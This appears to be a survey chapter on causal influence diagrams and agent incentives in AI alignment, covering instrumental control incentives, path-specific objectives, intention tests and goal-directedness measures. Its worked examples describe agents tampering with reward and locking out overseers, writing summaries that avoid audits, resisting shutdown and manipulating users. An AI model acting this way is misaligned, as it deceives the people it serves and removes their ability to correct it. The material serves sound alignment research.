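The left side is a nested counterfactual, in which the agent still makes its optimal decision and only $X$ changes. For the recommender, let $X$ be the user's later opinions and $d$ the decision to show cats. If the system showed pandas but the user had the opinions that seeing cats would have produced, the user would follow each suggestion with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.66 clicks. This differs from 2, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

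The definition requires only that the two sides differ. If the panda posts also slightly bored the user, and boredom reduced clicks, boredom would meet the definition too, even though the system gains nothing from it. Intending an outcome is a stricter condition.

The questions in the table below are slightly reworded from *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*. The conditions apply to diagrams with a single decision. An observation is useless if, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, it adds no information about any utility the decision can affect.

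| Incentive | Question | Condition on the graph | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | What does the agent want to know before deciding? | The variable would not be a useless observation | The student's high school |
| Response incentive | Which changes do optimal agents respond to? | A directed path leads from the variable to the decision, once useless observations are removed | The student's race |
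| Value of control | What would the agent like to control? | A directed path leads from the variable to utility, once useless observations are removed | The user's original opinions |
| Instrumental control incentive | What does the agent have both an interest in controlling and the ability to control? | A directed path leads from the decision through the variable to utility | The user's later opinions |

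Once the predictor has an applicant's school, adding race doesn't improve its prediction, but race still affects the prediction through the school. An optimal predictor can ignore gender. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute if changing the attribute would not change the decision. Carey and colleagues proved that an optimal policy with this property exists if and only if there is no response incentive on the attribute. In other cases a response incentive is desirable, for example when the variable is an instruction to shut down.

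### What a graph can rule out

The condition in the last row is sound and complete. Soundness means that if a graph lacks such a path, no model with that graph has an instrumental control incentive on $X$. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, the agent can't affect $X$, and if no path leads from $X$ to utility, changing $X$ doesn't change the agent's utility. In either case the two sides of the definition are equal.

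Completeness means that the condition rules out the incentive whenever the graph alone could do so. Carey and colleagues proved this by constructing, for any graph with such a path, a model in which the incentive exists. The decision is 0 or 1, and each variable along the path copies the one before it, so the final utility equals the decision. The agent chooses 1, but if $X$ took the value it would have if the decision were 0, the utility would be 0.

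A causal graph can show that an incentive is absent or that one is possible, but not that one exists. In the recommender's graph, the arrow from opinions to clicks allows for an effect of zero. The designer also needs the model's functions to know whether the incentive exists and how strong it is.

### Things the principal wants left alone

The instrumental control incentive suggests a test of alignment. A design is suspect if an optimal agent would gain by controlling something the principal wants left alone, such as her opinions, her oversight of the agent, or the channel that delivers its reward.

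The score-seeker that writes its own summaries fails this test because a path leads from the summary through the audit to its utility. But a helper with the manager's utility function may fail too. Audits lower her utility and can't correct the order, so the helper would also gain by writing summaries that avoid them. The test does distinguish the two agents on the supplier's score, which affects the score-seeker's utility and not the helper's. It can do so only because whoever drew the diagram wrote down what each agent wants. The test is therefore better suited to checking a proposed objective than to discovering an existing agent's motives.

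Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, used causal graphs to search for such paths systematically. They draw everything the agent can influence, including parts of the agent itself, and then check whether each node could be misleading or the agent could tamper with it. In one of their hypothetical cases, an automated system administrator notices that a variable in the computer's memory matches its reward. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it.

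They also defined misalignment as a quantity. Let $\dot u$ be the designer's utility function, averaged over whatever the agent can't observe, and $\tilde u$ the agent's, with both rescaled to a common average and spread. The misalignment of an agent that starts with policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\,|\dot u - \tilde u|\;\big|\; do(\pi_1 = \pi)\big]$$

The intervention sets only the agent's first policy, because the agent's actions may later change it. Everitt and Hutter proved that the designer's expected utility is at least the agent's own expected utility minus the misalignment. If the agent's expected utility is 1 and the misalignment is 0.3, the designer's is at least 0.7. It may be higher, since a weak agent with poor aims can still be useful. Like the EPIC distance on an expert's routes, the misalignment measure doesn't cover situations that the agent's policy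 doesn't reach.

### Taking a path out of the objective

Everitt and Hutter's remedy for the system administrator is to change how it evaluates plans. An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise the first of these sums, and they propose the second:

$$\sum_k \gamma^k r_k \qquad\qquad \sum_k \gamma^k \tilde R_t(h_k)$$

In the first, $r_k$ is whatever reward signal arrives at step $k$, so the agent can gain by tampering with the signal. In the second, the agent imagines its future actions and observations up to step $k$, written $h_k$, and evaluates them with its current reward function, $\tilde R_t$. It therefore gains nothing by changing the signal or the later reward function. It can still gain by falsifying its own observations, because $\tilde R_t$ is applied only to what the agent observes.

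The training method in *MONA* (2025) removes causal paths that run through later steps. An ordinary reinforcement learner has an instrumental control incentive on all later states and rewards. An agent trained with this method has that incentive only on the next state, its immediate reward, and an overseer's approval of the action. This prevents it from setting up a trick that takes several steps, though it could still gain by misleading the overseer.

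Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalised such remedies. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, with political beliefs as a possible example. Few designers would want to write down which beliefs a recommender should promote. Instead, the designer picks a default action $\bar a$ and trains the agent to maximise

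$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the utility of taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, if the delicate variables $\mathbf{Z}$ had developed as they would have under the default. With cats as the default, panda posts have a utility of 0.66 clicks and cat posts 0.97, so the recommender shows cats.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as if the person were still on the path, so the short way appears to earn nothing and the agent takes the long way. If it pushes the person in by accident while acting at random, it then takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often desirable, since the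 agent adapts to the change but never causes it as a means to its goal. The objective would also give the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

### What removing the path costs

The method makes an agent indifferent to delicate variables but doesn't stop it from affecting them. Safety therefore also requires stability, which means that side effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but doesn't break when used as a mallet.

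In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, users became more interested in whatever a recommender showed them. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and an accurate recommender caused more drift because it showed people the same topics more often. Carey's thesis adds the wider term impact incentive, which covers an optimal agent's influence on a variable either as a means or as a side effect.

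The designer also has to estimate the path-specific effect, which combines the delicate variables from one course of action with everything else from another. That combination never occurs in reality, so over more than one step, no experiment can establish the effect without further assumptions. A simulation can produce the combination.

Armstrong and Gorman show how learning from ordinary data can go wrong. In their example, an AI in a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and earns money when they buy weapons. A longsword and a flashy mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. A player who loses to an opponent with a mace overrates the weapon afterward and also starts learning to use one. To remove the manipulation, the designers reward the AI for the purchases it predicts the player would have made with their original opinion of the weapons.

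The AI then has to predict what a player with mace skills and the original opinion would buy, but its data include no such player. The data fit both the theory that opinions drive purchases and the theory that skills do. If the AI learns the second theory, it expects the player to buy the mace anyway and continues to arrange defeats by mace. The redesigned graph contains no path through opinions, but skills carry the same information. Carey and colleagues had warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can act as a proxy for another. In reply to Armstrong and Gorman, they agreed that an agent may influence a variable without having an incentive to control it. Partly to make this clear, they renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive".

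The verdict therefore depends on which variables the designer includes in the graph. Before Armstrong and Gorman added skills, the arrow from the choice of opponent to the purchase hid the effect of skills. The designer must also decide which variables are delicate, which is a moral choice, and must be able to measure them, which is hard for beliefs.

These results all describe optimal policies for a stated objective. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) points out that the relevant diagram represents what the learning algorithm optimises, which may differ from how the world works. The results do not show whether a trained system actually optimises the stated objective.

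### Several decisions and several agents

The four conditions in the table cover one decision, but most agents make many. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proved the first complete condition for the value of information with several decisions. It applies only to soluble diagrams, in which the agent can choose each decision rule optimally without knowing which rules its earlier decisions followed. A diagram is always soluble if the agent remembers all its past decisions and observations, and some diagrams with forgetful agents are soluble too.

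Suppose two copies of the clinic's AI order supplies on the same day and neither sees the other's order. The best rule for each depends on the rule the other follows, so the diagram isn't soluble. If the second copy instead saw everything the first saw and did, the diagram would be soluble. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) proves that information can be valuable in many insoluble diagrams, but no complete condition for them is known yet.

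Calculating the value of information is harder than checking whether it could have any value. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) measures the largest gain that better information could bring across a series of decisions. Computing this gain for perfect information is NP-complete even for an agent that forgets nothing, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case.

Diagrams with one agent also leave out strategic behaviour. The clinic's auditor has incentives too, and whether the AI gains by influencing an audit depends on how the auditor responds. If the clinic announces a larger penalty, the AI and the auditor may both change their behaviour, but a secret change to the penalty affects only the payoffs. Causal games extend influence diagrams to several decision-makers. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives a sound and complete account of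 the possible interventions in them, and *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) adds a version for games whose causal structure is uncertain.

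## Can a causal test reveal the reasons an agent acts on?

Drawing a causal influence diagram requires specifying what the agent wants, which is usually in doubt for a trained system. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for what an agent intends in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

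### Side effects and mixed motives

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to him and the garage is worth 4, so the fire leaves him 6 better off. If he were certain to get the payment without a fire, doing nothing would be worth 10 and he wouldn't light it, so he intends to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knows it will. But if something else were certain to destroy the car, doing nothing would still be worth 0 to him and he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

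Testing one outcome at a time can miss an agent's reasons. In another example, Alice gives to charity to help people, win her friends' approval, and get a tax deduction. None of these alone would persuade her. Suppose each is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so donating is worth 7. If she were guaranteed one benefit whether or not she donated, keeping her money would be worth only 4. She would still donate, so no single benefit passes the test. If she were guaranteed two, keeping her money would be worth 8, and she would stop donating.

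The definition therefore covers sets of outcomes, and an outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set that passes. Without a further condition, side effects could also count as intended. If Bob were certain of both the payment and the car's destruction, he would have no reason to light the fire, so that pair passes. Ward and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would pass. The payment passes on its own, so Bob doesn't intend the car's destruction. For Alice, any two of the three benefits form a minimal set, so she intends each of them. She doesn't intend to receive the newsletter that the charity starts sending her.

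The last refinement concerns circumstances. A spy sends enemy submarines false directions so that they will sail into a minefield. On some days the signal fails, and a submarine wanders into the minefield by chance. The spy wanted this to happen but didn't intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever the spy did. The full definition therefore fixes outcomes only in particular circumstances, and the set of circumstances must be minimal too. An agent following policy $\pi$ intentionally causes the outcomes $Y$ in the circumstances $W$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ such that

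$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi \mid W}\big]$$

and both $Y$ and $W$ are minimal. The right side is the agent's expected utility from the alternative if, in the circumstances $W$, the outcomes $Y$ were whatever $\pi$ would have made them.

Means to an end count as intended. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, to run the espresso machine and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it would skip any of these steps whose result was certain anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that an outcome can be intended only if a path in the diagram leads from the decision through that outcome to utility, which is also the graphical condition for an instrumental control incentive. An agent can have this incentive on an outcome without intending it. The recommender whose panda posts slightly bore the user has such an incentive on boredom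 but doesn't intend it, because making cat posts equally boring would not make them more attractive to the system.

Lawyers distinguish direct intent, such as Bob's intent to collect the money, from indirect intent, which covers side effects that a person knew were almost certain. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent. This limits what a principal can learn from the definition, since an agent with the wrong aims often does harm as a side effect. The clinic's score-seeker, for example, doesn't intend to leave the clinic badly supplied. The manager should therefore ask whether it intends what she wants, as well as whether it intends harm.

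### Four agents and four guarantees

In the table, the deterred score-seeker faces a 0.5 chance of an audit, so order A is worth 5 to it and order C is worth 4.

| Agent | Order | Guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-seeker, no audits | C | Every order scores 9 | A is as good as C |
| Deterred score-seeker | A | No order leads to a fine | C is worth 9 and A only 5 |
| Helper with the manager's forecast | A | Every order is worth 6 to the manager | C is as good as A |
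| Helper with its own forecast | B | In a bad season, every order is worth 10 to the manager | A is worth 9.2 and B only 8 |

The deterred score-seeker and the helper that shares the manager's forecast both order A, but the test shows that only the helper intends the outcome the manager wants. Without the fine, the score-seeker goes back to C, while the helper still prefers A. If the manager's supplies are certain to be as good as order A would make them, the helper no longer has a reason to prefer A, but the score-seeker still avoids C because of the fine.

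The test's result also depends on which alternative the agent's action is compared with. The deterred score-seeker prefers A to C because of the fine, but it prefers A to B because A scores 5 and B scores 4. It therefore intends both to avoid a fine and to get a score of 5.

The definition also handles the mistaken helper well. The helper orders B, and B's value in a bad season passes the test. B's result in a mild season fails, because giving order A that result would only make A worse. If the season turns out mild, the helper has caused a poor result that it didn't intend. Ward and colleagues give a similar example of a robotic surgeon that operates on a patient who would otherwise certainly die. If the patient dies during the operation, the robot caused the death without intending it.

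### From beliefs to behaviour

These verdicts all depend on how the agent sees the world. For example, Louis sets off by car to kill his uncle. Because he is nervous, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not know who the pedestrian was, so he did not intend to kill his uncle in that way. Ward and colleagues call this version of the definition subjective because it uses the agent's beliefs and utilities.

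The beliefs and utilities of most AI systems can't be observed directly, so intention also has a behavioural definition. This definition models an agent as a *policy oracle*, which gives the agent's policy for every possible change to the environment. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone fixes that outcome. As before, the outcomes and circumstances must be minimal. An observer can test for this kind of intention without knowing what the agent wants.

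Theorem 14 states that the two versions agree if the agent meets two conditions:

- It is robustly optimal, so it maximises expected utility after every alteration of the environment.
- It chooses its policy over the alternative only if it gains strictly more utility by doing so.

Suppose an optimal agent switches to another policy when someone fixes an outcome at the value its old policy would have produced. This doesn't change the old policy's utility. If the agent had not subjectively intended the outcome, the old policy would still be strictly better than the new one, and the agent would not have switched. So it must have intended the outcome. Conversely, if fixing an intended outcome makes the alternative strictly better, an optimal agent switches. If it only makes the two equal, an optimal agent could do either, and the second condition determines which. The first row of the table is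 such a tie. Once every order scores 9, a score-seeker might keep ordering C out of habit, and an observer would miss its intention.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this approach to intent as "behavioral rather than mentalistic". That is true of the second version, but it requires more than an ordinary record of behaviour because it depends on what the agent would do in altered circumstances, such as a winter without fines. This version could not distinguish two agents that acted alike after every alteration.

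The clinic could run the test by announcing that it will not fine anyone this winter, but the test works only if the agent believes the announcement. A score-seeker that suspects a trap will keep ordering A and look like a helper.

### A video game and a chatbot

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural version to reinforcement-learning agents in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from the left end of a level to collect a coin. By default, the coin is at the right end. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had found that agents trained on such levels learned to run to the end and ignored the coin if it was anywhere else. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

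If the coin is directly in front of such an agent, so that the agent is almost certain to get it, the agent still runs to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents trained on levels with coins in many places stop heading for the end once the coin is in front of them, so they did intend to get it. Applying the definition strictly would require checking every set of outcomes that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues admit is infeasible.

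They also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They altered a prompt to make some outcome certain and checked whether the meaning of GPT-4's reply changed. In one case, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When they altered the prompt to add that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin if the user was not allergic to it. Under the test, this change means that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

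In another case, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana" once. Asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana first, it agreed that this was a good choice, but when the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. So it intended "banana" and not "apple". In a further variant, GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It tried to elicit "monkey" first and moved on to "banana" once it had succeeded, so "monkey" was an intended means.

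In the last case, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When the user added, "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Taken literally, the test gives the awkward result that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make C-4, because it refused once the user claimed to know how already.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the recipe until the user named the explosive, which would make it like Louis, who did not recognise the pedestrian. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In that case, they think, teaching the user might count as intentional. This seems to infer too much from the test. An agent that knows what the text contains and translates it to be helpful foresees that the user will learn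 the recipe, but it need not want this, just as Bob did not want to destroy the car.

A sentence in a prompt fixes an outcome, but it also carries information and may change what the model is trying to do. The same doubt applies to the ambulance example, though the test's result is much more plausible there. Theorem 14 covers robustly optimal agents, and Ward and colleagues argue only that GPT-4 comes close to being one, because it adapts to new information in its prompt across a wide range of tasks. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models use a causal model in this way.

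### Finding the agent in the first place

The behavioural test assumes a system that adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water well, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if its customers cared more about cost.

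The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse that can go left or right over ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right and 0.3 if it goes left. If the cheese were on the right with probability only 0.1, these two probabilities would swap, and a mouse that had learned of the change would go left.

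Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a second one that stands for the rule governing it. In the mouse example, these second variables set how slippery the ice is, where the cheese tends to be, and how the mouse decides. Experiments then show which rules change when others are changed. The mouse's decision rule responds to changes in the ice, but it would stop doing so if the mouse had the same chance of cheese wherever it ended up. So the mouse's position is a means to its goal, the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions including optimal behaviour after every change, their algorithm recovers the correct diagram from such experiments, with the decisions and utilities marked.

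Such experiments could correct a hand-drawn diagram. One proposal for a safer recommender is to reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and the usual diagram shows no incentive to change those opinions. But developers often fit such a model to past clicks. If users had reacted differently to recommendations, the data, the predictions and the recommender's policy would all have been different. By the adaptation standard, the system is responding to its own influence on people. Kenton and colleagues conclude that inferences from a diagram are reliable only if no rule, except those for decisions, depends on the other rules.

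Two features of this account limit what it can reveal about motives. The variables it identifies as decisions or goals depend on which ones the researcher includes in the model. If the researcher left out the cheese, the algorithm would label the mouse's position as its goal. The account also doesn't count many finished AI systems as agents. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Likewise, a reinforcement-learning policy usually stops changing after training, so Kenton and colleagues generally count the training process, rather than the finished policy, as the agent.

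In CoinRun, testing the training process gives a different result from testing the finished policy. Training on levels with the coin in new places produces agents that look for the coin, so the training process adapts to where the coin is. A policy already trained on the default levels doesn't adapt, which matters because people would use the finished policy.

### Goals as predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical measure of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no answer. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that one may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function.

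For a single choice among $n$ options in situation $s$, it works as follows. For each value of a parameter $\beta$, the utility function $U$ predicts that the system takes option $d$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}$$

At $\beta = 0$ the prediction is a random choice, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a perfect maximiser. These are the most random policies that achieve a given expected utility, so they assume as little as possible beyond the goal. MEG takes the best-fitting $\beta$ and compares its predictions with random guessing:

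$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s)\big] - \log\tfrac{1}{n}$$

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best-fitting $\beta$ is log 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum, 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because MEG measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, not whether it succeeds. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change MEG, and MEG is 0 if utility depends only on things the system can't affect.

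When a system's utility function is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions for the one that best fits its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on small simulated grids in which an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they widened the goal from one square to four, the optimal agent's score with respect to the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

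For the clinic's problem, however, MEG gives the wrong answer. The deterred score-seeker always orders A, the best of three orders by the manager's utilities, so it scores the maximum, log 3 or about 1.10, with respect to her utility function. It scores only about 0.12 with respect to the supplier score, which is all it wants, although subtracting the fine from the supplier score would bring this back to 1.10. A helper with the same policy has the same scores. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues more generally that success at a task becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with other aims may find it useful to behave well.

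MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes a system's behaviour only in the situations it meets. They suggest that measuring MEG after changes to the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate the system's true goals from goals that merely fit its behaviour.

They also criticise *Discovering Agents* because its results depend on which variables researchers choose to stand for rules. The same mouse can be drawn with or without such variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two diagrams. MEG avoids this problem but depends on which variables the goal may concern. By its measure, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes would be of little use.

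*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes another measure, an "intention quotient", of how far an autonomous system acted intentionally when it caused harm.

### Are there goals to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of this measures a property of the system itself. If Dennett is right, a goal is a good explanation of behaviour, and several explanations can be equally good. They argue that a score then measures only how well a particular model fits the system.

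Some of their cases concern the mathematics. If there is no cheese in the grid, every policy is equally good at getting it, so a searching mouse and a wandering mouse look the same. Other cases concern what a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece or any cheese, may want to eat now or later, or may only want to stop being hungry. The last group has two mice that must each reason about what the other will do. Methods exist for such games, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

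Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical that looking inside the system can reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that most goals leave no distinctive mark in the weights, though they grant that the result may reflect the kind of classifier they used.

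The empty grid, where MEG is 0, is not a serious problem. MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none. An experimenter who wants to know whether the mouse is looking for cheese can add some. Changing the environment also helps distinguish between similar goals. If the mouse wants only that piece of cheese, it should ignore a replacement, and if it wants only to stop being hungry, it should ignore the cheese after a meal.

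There will always be descriptions of a goal that no experiment has yet told apart, but the tests can still be used. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the worry about interpretation by arguing that a measure of goal-directedness makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. The clinic manager only needs to know whether her AI would still order A if nobody could fine it, and that question has an answer whatever one thinks about the nature of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using the measures as heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

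The reply cannot provide a way to find goals that nobody thought of. If the AI also cares about something the manager has never considered, such as being the system that places next year's order, she won't know which outcome to guarantee. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still lists, as something to look for, precise definitions of goals and beliefs that could be used to measure an AI's own.

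### Several systems as one agent

Sometimes a group of systems has a goal that none of its members has. Actor-critic, a common design in reinforcement learning, has two parts. The critic's only objective is to accurately predict the reward that each action will bring, and the actor's is to choose the action that the critic rates highest. If one models the critic as the only agent, it appears to have no incentive to influence the world, but the system as a whole plainly seeks reward. Paul Christiano raised this with Kenton and colleagues' group in 2019 as a reason to distrust the diagrams.

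Kenton and colleagues suggested that a coarser diagram with a single agent would also describe the actor-critic system accurately. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond proved this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). They count a group as one agent if a simpler model, in which the group acts rationally towards some goal, gives the same results as the detailed model under corresponding interventions. For the actor-critic system, the simpler model has one agent whose utility is the reward.

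Any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so everything would count as an agent under a loose enough standard. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two settings, which is a weak form of the requirement to adapt.

They also treated collective agency as a matter of degree. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their countries would pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, predicted the new results as if each country were a single agent with its own utility function, and compared the errors with those from assuming that nothing had changed. Treating countries as agents reduced the error by 95.0% under a voting rule that makes people pay for the effect of their votes on others, and by 88.6% when the median vote won. When a randomly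 chosen citizen decided for everyone, it was 9.3% worse than assuming no change. The example is deliberately simple, but it bears on principals as well as agents, because whether a group has anything like a utility function for an AI to serve can depend on how the group makes its decisions.

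## What if agent and principal describe the world in different terms?

Comparing two utility functions only makes sense if both assign numbers to the same outcomes. The clinic manager cares whether her patients are well looked after, but her AI's model of the clinic may contain only stock levels, invoices and ratings. Until someone translates between the two descriptions, the question of whether the AI has her utility function has no answer. An ontology is the set of variables and categories that a person or AI uses to describe the world.

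Two ontologies can differ even if they predict equally well. Suppose the clinic gets one rating a month from patients and another from their relatives, each either good or poor. The manager's model contains a hidden fact, whether patients were well looked after that month. They are well looked after in half of all months, and each rating independently reflects this fact with probability 0.8, so the two ratings agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The AI's model has no hidden fact, only a rule that the relatives' rating matches the patients' 68% of the time. No number of ratings could favour either model, but only the manager's includes whether patients were well looked after, which is what she cares about.

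One possible translation values each month by the probability of good care that the manager would infer from the ratings, which is 0.94 if both are good, 0.5 if they differ and 0.06 if both are poor. Another uses only the patients' rating. The two translations disagree about every month in which the ratings differ, and the AI's model gives no reason to prefer either.

### Models of each other's minds

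G Gordon Worley's last two statements of alignment, from 2018, try to do without a shared set of choices. Worley argued that an agent only ever compares its own thoughts about the options, so an AI, A, and a human, H, can't have the same set. A can, however, have a model of H's thoughts and preferences. If $\preceq_{A/H}$ is A's model of what H prefers, Statement 4 counts A as aligned if, for all $x$ and $y$ in its model of H's thoughts,

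$$x \preceq_{A/H} y \;\Rightarrow\; x \preceq_A y$$

So A has to prefer whatever it thinks H prefers. Worley pointed out that a crude enough model of H makes this trivial to satisfy. If the AI's model of the manager contains a single thought, "the order arrived", there is nothing to compare it with, so the AI passes. The score-seeker also passes if it models her as someone who wants a high supplier score. The manager can't see the AI's model, so she can't check it.

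Statement 5 adds a condition on H's model of A:

$$x \preceq_{H/A} y \;\Rightarrow\; x \preceq_H y$$

Statement 5 improves on Statement 4, which accepts an AI that is indifferent to everything, as Statement 1 did. If the manager knows that the AI is indifferent, Statement 5 rejects it, because she would have to be indifferent too. But the new condition depends on her model of the AI being right. Suppose the deterred score-seeker has convinced her that it wants a well-run clinic, and it believes that she wants a high score. Both conditions can then hold, and the AI counts as aligned because each party is mistaken about the other.

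The natural repair is to require accurate models, but this needs the same missing translation, because checking whether the AI's model of the manager is accurate means matching the items in it to her actual thoughts. The wording of Worley's Statement 5 has a related flaw, because it applies both conditions to H's own thoughts, which he had argued A can't have.

### A corridor longer than expected

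An agent can face the same problem alone when it learns a better model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent with a classical physics model whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that may not include atoms, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

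One way out is to define the goal over the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejected this because people care about the world, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. He instead looked for a map $\phi$ from the new model to the old one. For each new state $s'$, the map gives a probability to each old state $s$ that might correspond to it, and the agent uses the average of the old utilities:

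$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

To choose $\phi$, de Blanc introduced a second map from the old model back to the new. An agent can then predict the result of an action directly in the new model, or it can translate its state into the old model, predict there and translate the result back. De Blanc's method picks the pair of maps that brings these two predictions as close together as possible. The same criterion also covers predictions that start from the old model, and it compares observations as well as states.

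In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the map that a computer search found, the resulting utilities, and what they would have been if the agent had instead wanted to stand on the second square from the left.

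| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility, goal was old square 4 | Utility, goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the answer is intuitive. For the other goal, the new middle square is worth half as much as the second square, only because it sits symmetrically between two old squares. If the programmer had wanted the agent on the second square because the light switch is there, the middle square would be worth nothing.

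The method matches states by how they behave and how they look to the agent, but people may care about states for other reasons. If two states in the old model behaved and looked alike, swapping them in the map would not change how well it fits, even if the programmer valued one and dreaded the other. The search also found several locally optimal maps, and de Blanc reported the best one from ten random starts. He called the method "ad-hoc". It works only for models with finitely many states, and it takes too much computation for large ones.

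### What people's values refer to

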